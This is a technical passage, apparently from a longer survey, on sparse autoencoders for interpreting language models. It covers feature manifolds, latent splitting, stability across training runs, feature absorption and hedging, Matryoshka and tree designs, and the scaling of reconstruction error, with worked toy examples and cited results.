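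Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found several such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. Days form a loop, ages and temperatures lie along curves, and colours form a curved surface with hue running around it. Other researchers have found that quantities with no upper limit, such as counts, lie along an open line or curve. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation vector gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually. The model therefore seems to use the positions between the named days too.

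A dictionary can represent a circle as several latents that each cover one part of it, just as a program that can place only point sources would represent a ring-shaped nebula as a string of points.

The table shows the effect for a circle of radius 1, with latents spaced equally around it. Reconstructing a point exactly requires at most two active latents, the ones on either side of it.

| Latents on the circle | Average sum of strengths, exact reconstruction | Largest error if only one latent can be active |
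|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle. But each additional latent lowers the L1 penalty a little, because more points lie close to the direction of a single latent. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents.

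These small gains can reduce the loss more than learning a rare feature would. Suppose the circle is active on one token in ten and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. Going from 8 to 16 latents on the circle lowers the average loss by about 0.0004, or 0.00005 per added latent. A latent for a new feature of strength 1 that occurs on one token in 100,000 lowers the average loss by about 0.00001. An autoencoder that minimised the loss would therefore add latents to the circle first.

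Michaud and colleagues simulated this competition with one common curved feature and many rarer, simple ones. When the gains from adding latents to the curved feature declined slowly enough, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents represented the curved feature. A count of latents would have overstated the number of features by a factor of more than 30.

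Real dictionaries may not behave this way. When the artificial points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped gaining from extra latents much earlier. Features in language models may vary in strength like this, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

### When splitting cannot be avoided

The gains in the second column of the table come from the L1 penalty, but a limit on the number of active latents can force splitting even without one. Suppose a feature varies freely in d dimensions and at most k latents can be active for it. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough, or d + 1 if strengths cannot be negative. If k is smaller, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the number of directions needed to keep the error below ε grows at least in proportion to

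(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a circle with one active latent, d is 2 and k is 1, so halving the permitted error doubles this bound, consistent with the last column of the table. For a five-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error multiplies the bound by 16.

The result depends on how many latents can be active for one feature. Most autoencoders in current use allow dozens of active latents per token, so they could easily use two for the circle formed by the days of the week, and geometry alone doesn't require them to split it. But all the features present on a token share these latents, and features with many dimensions can use them all.

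Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on artificial data with TopK autoencoders. When they cut the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647. For a 4-dimensional feature, that number stayed near 8. They also proved that adding directions can lower an L1-penalised loss even when the existing directions already span the feature. The proof does not cover TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty.

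The rule that activates latents also affects which features an autoencoder can isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. If temperature lay along a straight line, one latent could detect "hot", but no single latent could detect "mild" without also responding to either hot or cold. TopK keeps only the most active latents, so whether one latent is active depends on the others. This makes the boundaries more flexible, but the fixed number of active latents suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that changing the design can reveal some concepts and hide others.

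### Groups of latents and subspaces

Describing latents one at a time will miss a feature that is spread across many of them. Bhalla and colleagues studied this spreading using artificial mixtures of known shapes. When very few latents could be active, separate latents covered different parts of each shape. When about four could be active, a small fixed group often represented a whole shape. When many could be active, the latents overlapped and became redundant.

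Autoencoders for real language models seem to fall between these patterns. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same research, gives the example of temperature in Llama 3.1 8B, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both descriptions of the latents are correct, but neither shows that the model represents temperature as a continuous scale.

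Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents after training by which tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. Exclusion is informative because latents for distant parts of a curve are rarely active together. They recovered known shapes and found new ones with this method, but consider it unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things.

Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder design, SASA, replaces single directions with small groups of directions. The encoder computes several numbers for each group, keeps the groups whose numbers form the longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. SASA limits only the number of active groups, so splitting a feature within a group brings no advantage. A penalty discourages the use of unnecessary dimensions within each group.

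For GPT-2 Small, they used 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. They compared SASA with three standard designs with the same total number of directions. The prediction score in the table is 100 percent if the language model predicts text as well from reconstructions as from the original activations. Member identification measures how well a classifier using one group or up to six latents can tell, for example, which weekday a text mentions.

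| Measure | SASA | Best standard design |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Member identification | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The result for member identification probably overstates SASA's advantage. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the standard latents by how well they detected any weekday, which favours general latents over ones for individual days. A classifier given a separate latent for each day might have done much better.

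Their interventions on Mistral-7B are stronger evidence. They chose prompts that the model normally completed with the name of a month, with a probability of 86 percent. Removing the part of the activation vector in one selected group's subspace reduced that probability to 41 percent, while doing the same for a control group left it at 85 percent or more. The codes of another group, the main one for months, preserved the months' circular order.

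But SASA does not determine how many features there are. One of its groups in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, with a separate region for each. We could call this one feature for time or four features that share a subspace, and the experimenter's choice of six directions per group affects which of these the autoencoder can represent. The lower interpretability score may reflect the same difficulty, because a short description of such a group gives little information about when it is active.

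### Differences between training runs

Researchers can also look for arbitrary splits by training the same autoencoder again with a different random seed, since runs that disagree cannot all be right. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B with different seeds but otherwise identical training shared only about 30 percent of their latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. They counted a latent as reappearing in a run if that run's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of them and unstable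 if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

Training on ten times as much data made more of the TopK latents stable, but about 8 percent were still unstable. Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to surface details, such as fragments of words. Removing a set of stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

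Stability also distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which automated interpretability failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Stability is therefore better evidence than a good description that a latent reflects something the network learned.

A stable latent is not necessarily indivisible, though. Two runs can split a feature in the same way, as Makelov and colleagues' autoencoders partly did with the order of the names. The ReLU design is the most stable in the table, but its L1 penalty also makes it more likely to learn combinations such as "blue square".

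### Are subspaces more stable than directions?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features explain some of the disagreement between runs. Eight latents around a circle can be rotated together without changing the loss, so each run may place them differently. The runs would then find the same plane but different directions within it. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) had already reported this pattern for other kinds of learned features, whose subspaces were often stable across runs.

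Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Features that share a small subspace can therefore produce unstable latents.

In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents also lay in similar subspaces from run to run. The main subspace from one run accounted for another run's unstable directions nearly as well as for its own. But these subspaces were much larger than a plane. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable directions filled 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. The result shows that the unstable directions are not random, but it does not identify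 particular features that the runs split differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their evidence does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with many similar neighbours were more stable in Pythia-70M, which complicates the explanation. They had expected these latents to be less stable, because a crowded region would leave more freedom to rotate them.

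This could have been an artefact of how they matched latents. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Neighbouring latents in a ring of eight are only 45 degrees apart, so every latent would still have a match however far the ring turned. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The typical correlation was 0.90, and even higher in the most crowded regions. The correlation for the second-best match was close to zero. Most stable latents in this model therefore seem to be real counterparts rather than neighbours on the same curve.

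Agreement between runs also depends heavily on how many latents can be active at once. In the same study, 64 percent of latents were stable across three runs when the limit was 64, but only 3 percent were when it was 256. With the limit at 256, most latents were rarely or never used, but even among those in regular use, only about 16 percent were stable.

To make latents more reproducible, Gerasimov and colleagues collected them from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often as the starting point for a new dictionary. After brief additional training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far more stable latents. But the researchers still fixed the number of latents in advance, at 16,384.

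## Feature absorption and hedging

When a latent splits, each resulting latent usually still has a clear rule. In the previous section's example, one latent responds to words beginning with a capital "L" and the other to words beginning with a lowercase "l". Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent remains, and its strongest examples suggest that it covers the whole category, but it does not respond to some members that have a more specific latent. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might never respond to "short", because the latent for "short" carries both the S direction and the direction specific to that word.

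### Why sparsity causes absorption

Suppose feature 1 is "begins with S" and feature 2 is "short", with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1. Feature 2 occurs only when feature 1 does, and each has strength 1 when present. The proof in *A is for Absorption* uses two latents and a number δ between 0 and 1, the share of the parent's direction that has moved into the child's latent:

u₁ = w₁ − δw₂ and d₁ = w₁

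u₂ = w₂ and d₂ = w₂ + δw₁

| Input | Strength of latent 1 | Strength of latent 2 | Reconstruction | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | w₁ | 1 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | w₁ + w₂ | 2 − δ |

On the joint input, the decoder adds (1 − δ)w₁ and w₂ + δw₁, so the δ terms cancel and the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. But the sum of strengths falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. If feature 1 is present on 25 percent of inputs and feature 2 on 5 percent, the average sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25. As with the blended pair of stars, the reconstructed total is correct but wrongly divided between the sources.

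In the earlier example of rival dictionaries, the wrong dictionary had the lower penalty only if the two features occurred together often enough. Absorption lowers the penalty no matter how rare the child feature is, because the parent is present whenever the child is, so a latent that combines the two never adds the parent where it is absent.

The proof lets d₂ grow longer than 1, which most autoencoders do not allow. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) repeats the argument with directions of fixed length. Latent 2 then needs a strength of 1.41 to rebuild both features, so the joint sum falls from 2 to 1.41 and the average from 0.30 to 0.27. A TopK autoencoder does not penalize latent strengths, but absorption still frees one of its k active latents for something else.

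Training produced this solution in an autoencoder with four latents and four perpendicular features. The autoencoder recovered all the features when they were independent, but absorbed the parent feature when one feature implied another. Absorption can therefore occur without superposition or a shortage of latents.

Absorption can also be partial. When the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, the parent's latent had a strength of 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when the parent was alone. Variation in the parent's strength had a similar effect, because one combined latent cannot adjust the two features separately, so the parent's latent has to supply a correction.

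### The first-letter experiment

In the main test in *A is for Absorption*, Gemma 2 2B had to name the first letter of a word after a few worked examples. The researchers trained linear probes to read the letter from the activation vector at the word and compared them with the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries. No dictionary's latents matched the probes.

One latent in layer 3 detected words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly. A latent for "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added about as much of the probe's direction as the general latent would have.

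To test whether the model used that component, the researchers removed latents one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than removing any other. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore using the S component inside the "short" latent.

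The absorption rate is the share of words, among those the probe classifies correctly, for which the main latents for the letter do not activate and another latent represents the letter instead. That other latent must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and removing it must have an effect at least 1.0 larger than removing the next most important latent. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 40 active latents per token.

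The original measure probably undercounts absorption because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the word itself has no effect. SAEBench uses a variant that looks for latents pointing along the probe's direction instead of removing latents. This variant works in later layers but gives no evidence that the model uses the information in those latents.

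First letters also form an unusually clean hierarchy, since every token for "short" begins with S. The rate could be quite different for a looser category, such as deceptive text.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary might have no latent for "short", so nothing would absorb the S direction. But it would then be prone to feature hedging. When a dictionary is too narrow to give two correlated features separate latents, it mixes part of one feature into the latent for the other (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, *Feature Hedging*, 2025).

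Suppose a dictionary has a latent for feature 1 but none for feature 2, and that this latent has strength 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. The decoder has no other information about feature 2, so it minimises squared error by adding feature 2's average strength in each case. When feature 1 is absent, the learned offset c supplies this average. When feature 1 is present, the latent's dictionary direction has to make up the difference, so the best direction is

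d₁ = w₁ + (q₁ − q₀)w₂

where q₁ is the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present and q₀ the probability when it is absent. The table applies this to four cases.

| Relation between the features | q₁ | q₀ | Amount of w₂ in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

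When Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with a single latent on these four cases, the latents mixed in feature 2 with the same signs. The mixing changed both the encoder and the decoder, whereas absorption changes only the parent's encoder vector. A stronger L1 penalty prevented mixing for the positively correlated pair, where a mixed latent would also respond to feature 2 alone, but did not help in the hierarchical or negatively correlated cases. With two latents, the autoencoder learned both correlated features correctly.

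To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had been mixing in features that the new latents represent, their directions should lose those components. On Gemma 2 2B, the old directions shifted along the new ones by more than chance would explain. The shift was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present with 65,536.

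In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets. This fits hedging well, but other shifts may have different causes. For example, latents spread around a circle would also shift when a new one is added.

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so changing the size trades one problem for the other.

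### Choosing the number of active latents

Even a dictionary with enough latents will mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Suppose two perpendicular features each occur alone on 15 percent of inputs and together on 20 percent, always at strength 1, but only one latent can be active per input. The correct dictionary reconstructs single features perfectly but misses one feature whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.20. Tilting each direction towards the other feature, to (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), gives an error of 0.2 on every input with an active feature and lowers the average to 0.10, even though neither latent now matches a true feature.

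*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) proves a version of this result and tests it on artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 are active on average. The autoencoder learned the correct features when L0 was set to 11, but mixed them when L0 was set to 5. At the lower setting, its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. Researchers usually compare dictionaries by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which in this case would lead them to reject the correct one.

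Setting L0 too high also produces mixtures. For example, the rival dictionary described earlier needs two active latents to reconstruct one feature. If L0 allows two and there is no L1 penalty, the loss is no lower for the correct dictionary. In the experiment with 50 features, an L0 of 18 still left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged all of them. Lowering L0 to the correct value during training repaired the dictionary, but raising it from too low a value did not fully repair it.

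For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between dictionary directions, since latents that mix in the same features should point in more similar directions. In artificial data, this overlap was smallest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes also worked best around that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

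That is good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but not that 200 is the right value. On Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and the best value differed between letters. A single L0 may therefore be too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU autoencoders did better than BatchTopK at high L0, possibly because each latent has its own threshold.

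### Matryoshka autoencoders

The most widely tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues arrange 65,536 latents in a fixed order and train five nested groups of them to each reconstruct the activation vector on its own. The groups are the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The total loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

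If the latent for S belongs to the first group and the one for "short" to a later group, absorption increases the first group's reconstruction error. When the S latent does not activate on "short", that group's reconstruction lacks the S direction, and no later latent can supply it. In the two-feature example, with latent 1 as the whole first group, absorbing a share δ adds δ² to the first group's squared error on joint inputs. With an L1 penalty of weight λ on both groups, it also reduces the penalty by 2λδ. The total loss is smallest at δ = λ, so with λ = 0.1 the best share falls from 1 to 0.1.

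On Gemma 2 2B with 40 active latents, a Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and needed one latent per first letter instead of three. It explained 70 percent of the variance, only slightly less than BatchTopK's 72 percent, but took about 50 percent longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" and "Sue" once a larger ordinary dictionary gained latents for those names. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact.

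Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on the two SAEBench tests that delete latents, but the audit described earlier found those tests unreliable. The first-letter result is better evidence because that test compares latents with a probe trained separately from any dictionary.

The inner groups are narrow dictionaries, so they show hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the child's direction from the parent's reading vector, while hedging adds some. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. With one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight suited all of them. Reducing the weights moderately still improved several scores on Gemma 2 2B.

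*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also does not guarantee that dictionaries learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Penalising inconsistency

Jin and colleagues change the penalty instead of the order of the latents. They treat a latent's strengths across a batch as a vector and penalise its length. Suppose a parent feature is present on five inputs and its child only on the last.

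| Solution | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Sum of strengths | Sum of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6.00 | 3.24 |
| One third absorbed | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.67 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.05 | 5.72 | 3.16 |
| Fully absorbed | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.41 | 5.41 | 3.41 |

The ordinary L1 penalty favours full absorption, whereas the new penalty is higher for full absorption than for the other two options. It is lowest when a third of the parent is absorbed, so it limits absorption without eliminating it. That share shrinks as the parent occurs more often without the child. In trained autoencoders, Jin and colleagues found that the penalty pushed towards less absorption for 88 percent of 4,555 absorbing pairs.

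Applying the penalty to every pair of latents would also merge unrelated features, so they apply it only between each latent and the one with the most similar direction, and increase its weight with their similarity. They report less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. However, similarity is an imperfect guide because separate features, such as "Christmas" and "December", may also have similar directions.

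### Does nesting find a hierarchy or impose one?

A Matryoshka SAE puts general latents before specific ones because its loss rewards that order. Bussmann and colleagues themselves describe the latents' structure as imposed. The SAE would produce some order of this kind even for a network without a hierarchy, so the order alone is not evidence about the network's own structure.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) imposes more structure by assigning each latent a parent and allowing it to be active only when that parent is. If the S latent is the parent of the "short" latent, the "short" latent cannot replace it, because silencing the S latent would silence the "short" latent too. The "short" latent could still absorb the S direction if training assigned it a different parent. During training, the method periodically moves inactive latents to parents with more error left to explain.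 Cao and colleagues report that its dictionaries match or beat existing designs on absorption and splitting.

Cao and colleagues also show that such a method can easily produce a false hierarchy. One latent for expressions of time had a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was also weakly active on those words. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on about 20 percent of tokens, so it qualified as the parent of almost any other latent. They therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to find the direction that best detects the child's cases, and require the dictionary directions of both child and parent to point partly along it. This condition rejected both false parents.

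Evidence from dictionaries without any nesting would be a better answer to the objection. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, looked for it in ordinary TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M. They use "absorption" in a different sense, for a dictionary that represents a family such as apple, banana and pear by one shared direction for fruit. If k children are active, each consisting of the shared direction plus a separate part of length α, representing them individually costs λk, where λ is the cost of one active latent. Using only the shared direction costs λ plus an error of α²k. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

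λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For three active children with α = 0.5, that is whenever λ exceeds 0.375.

Zhang and colleagues used word families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, to measure how much better each dictionary matched the parent's direction than the children's. The differences between families followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on families not used to design the test. Groups of unrelated words did not show this pattern. The result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the researchers developed this measure after their original, preregistered one proved to depend mainly on family size, and because the control groups did not match the real families in word frequency.

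The objection is therefore right about the method, but it does not show that the hierarchies the method finds are false. For first letters, there is separate evidence that the model uses the general feature, so the Matryoshka SAE restored a real feature. Other pairs of general and specific features need a similar check. An ordinary sparsity penalty also has a bias, since it favours dictionaries in which a general feature is absorbed into its special cases.

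### Relying on a latent as a detector

Absorption matters most when someone treats an inactive latent as evidence that a property is absent. A latent for deceptive text could have an accurate description and few false alarms, yet miss every instance of one common kind of deception because that kind has its own latent. Running the detector again on the same input would give the same result, and lowering the threshold would not help if the latent's activation is exactly zero. Overall recall could still be high if the missed kind is rare in the test set.

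Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent has the same kind of gaps. So a user should look at the inputs a latent misses as well as its strongest examples, and check whether other latents are consistently active on those missed inputs.

In the two-feature derivation, the parent's dictionary direction is still w₁ after absorption, and its dot product with the activation vector is 1 even when the parent latent is inactive. Another check is therefore to compute this dot product directly. This could recover some missed cases, though in a real model it would also pick up interference.

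Edits have the same weakness. Switching off the S latent leaves the S direction in place wherever another latent carries it. The first-letter experiment tested edits meant to change a word's first letter by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's. Some words changed completely and others not at all. Finding such gaps requires labelled examples, which are also enough to train a linear probe.

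## Reconstruction error and what it contains

Absorption and hedging put information under the wrong latents, but a dictionary also leaves part of each activation vector out altogether. After fitting the stars in an image, an astronomer subtracts them and looks at what remains. If the remainder resembles the detector's known noise, the fit is probably as good as the data allow. For a sparse autoencoder, the remainder is the reconstruction error

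e = h − ĥ

where h is the activation vector and ĥ is its reconstruction. Activation vectors have no detector noise to compare e with, so nobody knows how large it should be. Researchers call it dark matter, another term from astronomy.

### Three measures of what is missing

Published figures for the missing part measure three different things:

- Unexplained variance is the average squared length of e, divided by the average squared distance of h from its mean.
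- Performance loss is how much worse the language model predicts text when ĥ replaces h.
- The error share of a circuit is the fraction of the influence on the output that passes through e instead of through latents.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated dimensions, a and b, with mean 0 and variances 9 and 1. The model's score for some next token is 0.1a + 2b. Dictionary A reconstructs a perfectly and omits b, while dictionary B does the opposite. In the table, the variance of the token's score is a simple stand-in for performance, and the error share is calculated for the input (3, 1).

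| Measure | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | 10% | 90% |
| Variance of the token's score lost | 98% | 2% |
| Influence passing through the error | 87% | 13% |

Dictionary A reconstructs the activations far better but loses nearly everything that matters for this token.

Real dictionaries leave a substantial share of the variance unexplained. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that each of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, therefore left up to 35 percent unexplained.

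How large the performance loss appears depends heavily on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their autoencoder of 16 million latents, they recovered 98.2 percent of the performance lost by setting the activations to zero. Yet the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures can be true because setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions. If the prediction loss were normally 2.0 and rose to 12.0 with zeros, recovering 98.2 percent of that increase would mean a loss of 2.18. Closing the remaining gap of 0.18 by ordinary training can take a lot of computation. Other researchers use the average activation as their baseline instead of zeros, and Shi and colleagues warn that percentages computed from different baselines are not comparable.

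The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Gurnee reported in 2024 that reconstruction errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same length. Follow-up studies found no such gap when they compared the errors with changes along the difference between two real activation vectors. The errors therefore seem to be no more harmful than other changes that resemble real activations.

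### How the error falls with dictionary width

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes until the error stopped falling. A power law in the number of latents fitted the results much better when they added a constant. For GPT-4 autoencoders with n latents, k of them active, their fit was

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. With k = 32 active latents, the formula reduces to about 1.49n^(−0.163) + 0.20, where n is the total number of latents. Increasing n from 131,072 to 16.8 million lowers the first term from 0.22 to 0.10, but the constant stays at 0.20. With 128 active latents, the constant is 0.18.

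Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents. Shi and colleagues give the fitted unexplained variance for a dictionary of d latents as

0.186 + 2.708d^(−0.317)

| Latents | Falling part | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.251 |
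| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.219 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.004 | 0.190 |

Halving the part of the error that decreases with width takes about nine times as many latents. If the constant part were a true lower limit, more than a sixth of the variance would remain unexplained at any width.

The fit does not prove that there is a floor, because other curves match the same numbers. For example, 0.372d^(−0.04) + 12.8d^(−0.555) stays within about 0.001 of the fitted curve from 16,384 latents to a million, but it has no constant term and falls to zero as d grows. At a billion latents it gives 0.163 instead of 0.190, so the two curves would differ only modestly even for a dictionary a thousand times wider than the largest one measured.

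A dictionary with unlimited latents could give every activation vector its own direction, so in principle no error floor can depend on width alone. The constant therefore describes the error that a particular training method approaches at practical sizes and a fixed sparsity. Superposition theory does not supply a floor either, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, its lower bounds on interference concern linear readouts of feature strengths, not the error of a nonlinear autoencoder.

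Practical limits may matter more than the constant. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens Gao and colleagues needed grew roughly as n^0.65, more slowly than the number of latents, n. They note that this cannot continue indefinitely, because the training data per latent would shrink towards zero. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

### What the error could contain

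Some of the error may come from rare features. Omitting a feature of strength 1 that occurs on one token in a million adds only 0.000001 to the average squared error, but omitting a million such features adds 1, as much as omitting a feature of strength 1 active on every token. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. Templeton and colleagues suggested that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens might take a dictionary of about a billion latents.

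Other features may be common but weak. The sparsity penalty, or the limit on active latents, favours stronger features and leaves the weak ones out. If hundreds of weak features are active at once, their sum can look like random noise, just as stars too faint and crowded to separate merge into a glow.

The error may also contain a dense background that is not a sparse sum, like the diffuse gas in an image of the sky. Gao and colleagues suggested unstructured noise as a possible source of their constant. As a check, they trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors. The error scaled as dictionary width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 activations. Doubling the width therefore reduces the error by about 3 percent on noise and 16 percent on activations. A component that improves so slowly would look like a constant over any practical range of widths, as the alternative curve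 above illustrates.

Shrinkage probably accounts for little of the error in newer designs. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the original vectors. If every reconstruction were 10 percent too short but otherwise perfect, the squared error would be only 1 percent of the original squared length. The missing length may instead come from omitting part of the vector. A reconstruction that left out a part perpendicular to the rest, containing 20 percent of the squared length, would be about 11 percent too short even if it were otherwise perfect.

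Curved features also add error, but more latents can reduce it, so curvature alone does not imply a constant error term that remains at every dictionary width.

Finally, the autoencoder introduces errors when it activates the wrong latents or gives the right ones the wrong strengths. Engels and colleagues use a simple model in which the reconstruction error is the sum of features not yet learned, a dense background and these introduced errors.

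### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tried to tell these parts apart by testing how much of the error a linear function of the activation vector h could predict. Suppose a three-dimensional layer has one feature along each axis, and a dictionary reconstructs the first two perfectly but lacks the third. The error is then (0, 0, h₃), which a linear map can compute exactly from h. Errors from latents that switch on or off at the wrong moment are usually not a linear function of h.

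The linear maps were fitted on 150,000 of about 247,000 activation vectors from ordinary text and tested on the rest. They explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error, averaged over dimensions, depending on which Gemma Scope dictionary was tested. This share was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents.

The squared length of the error was even easier to predict, with 70 to 95 percent of its variance explained. One would expect this if the error consisted of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. For example, two on-off features with strengths 2 and 3 can produce the vectors (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), whose squared lengths are 4, 9 and 13. The dot product of each vector with (2, 3) equals its squared length.

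Large and small dictionaries had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens. A developer can therefore use a small autoencoder to predict which texts a much larger one will reconstruct badly.

These results do not show that researchers can already explain the predictable part of the error. The autoencoder computes its reconstruction from h, so h determines the error, and predictability measures only how simple that relation is. A dictionary that always returned zero would have e = h, which a linear map predicts perfectly, so high predictability can mean that the dictionary has learned little. A dense background can also be linearly predictable, so the predictable part need not consist of features.

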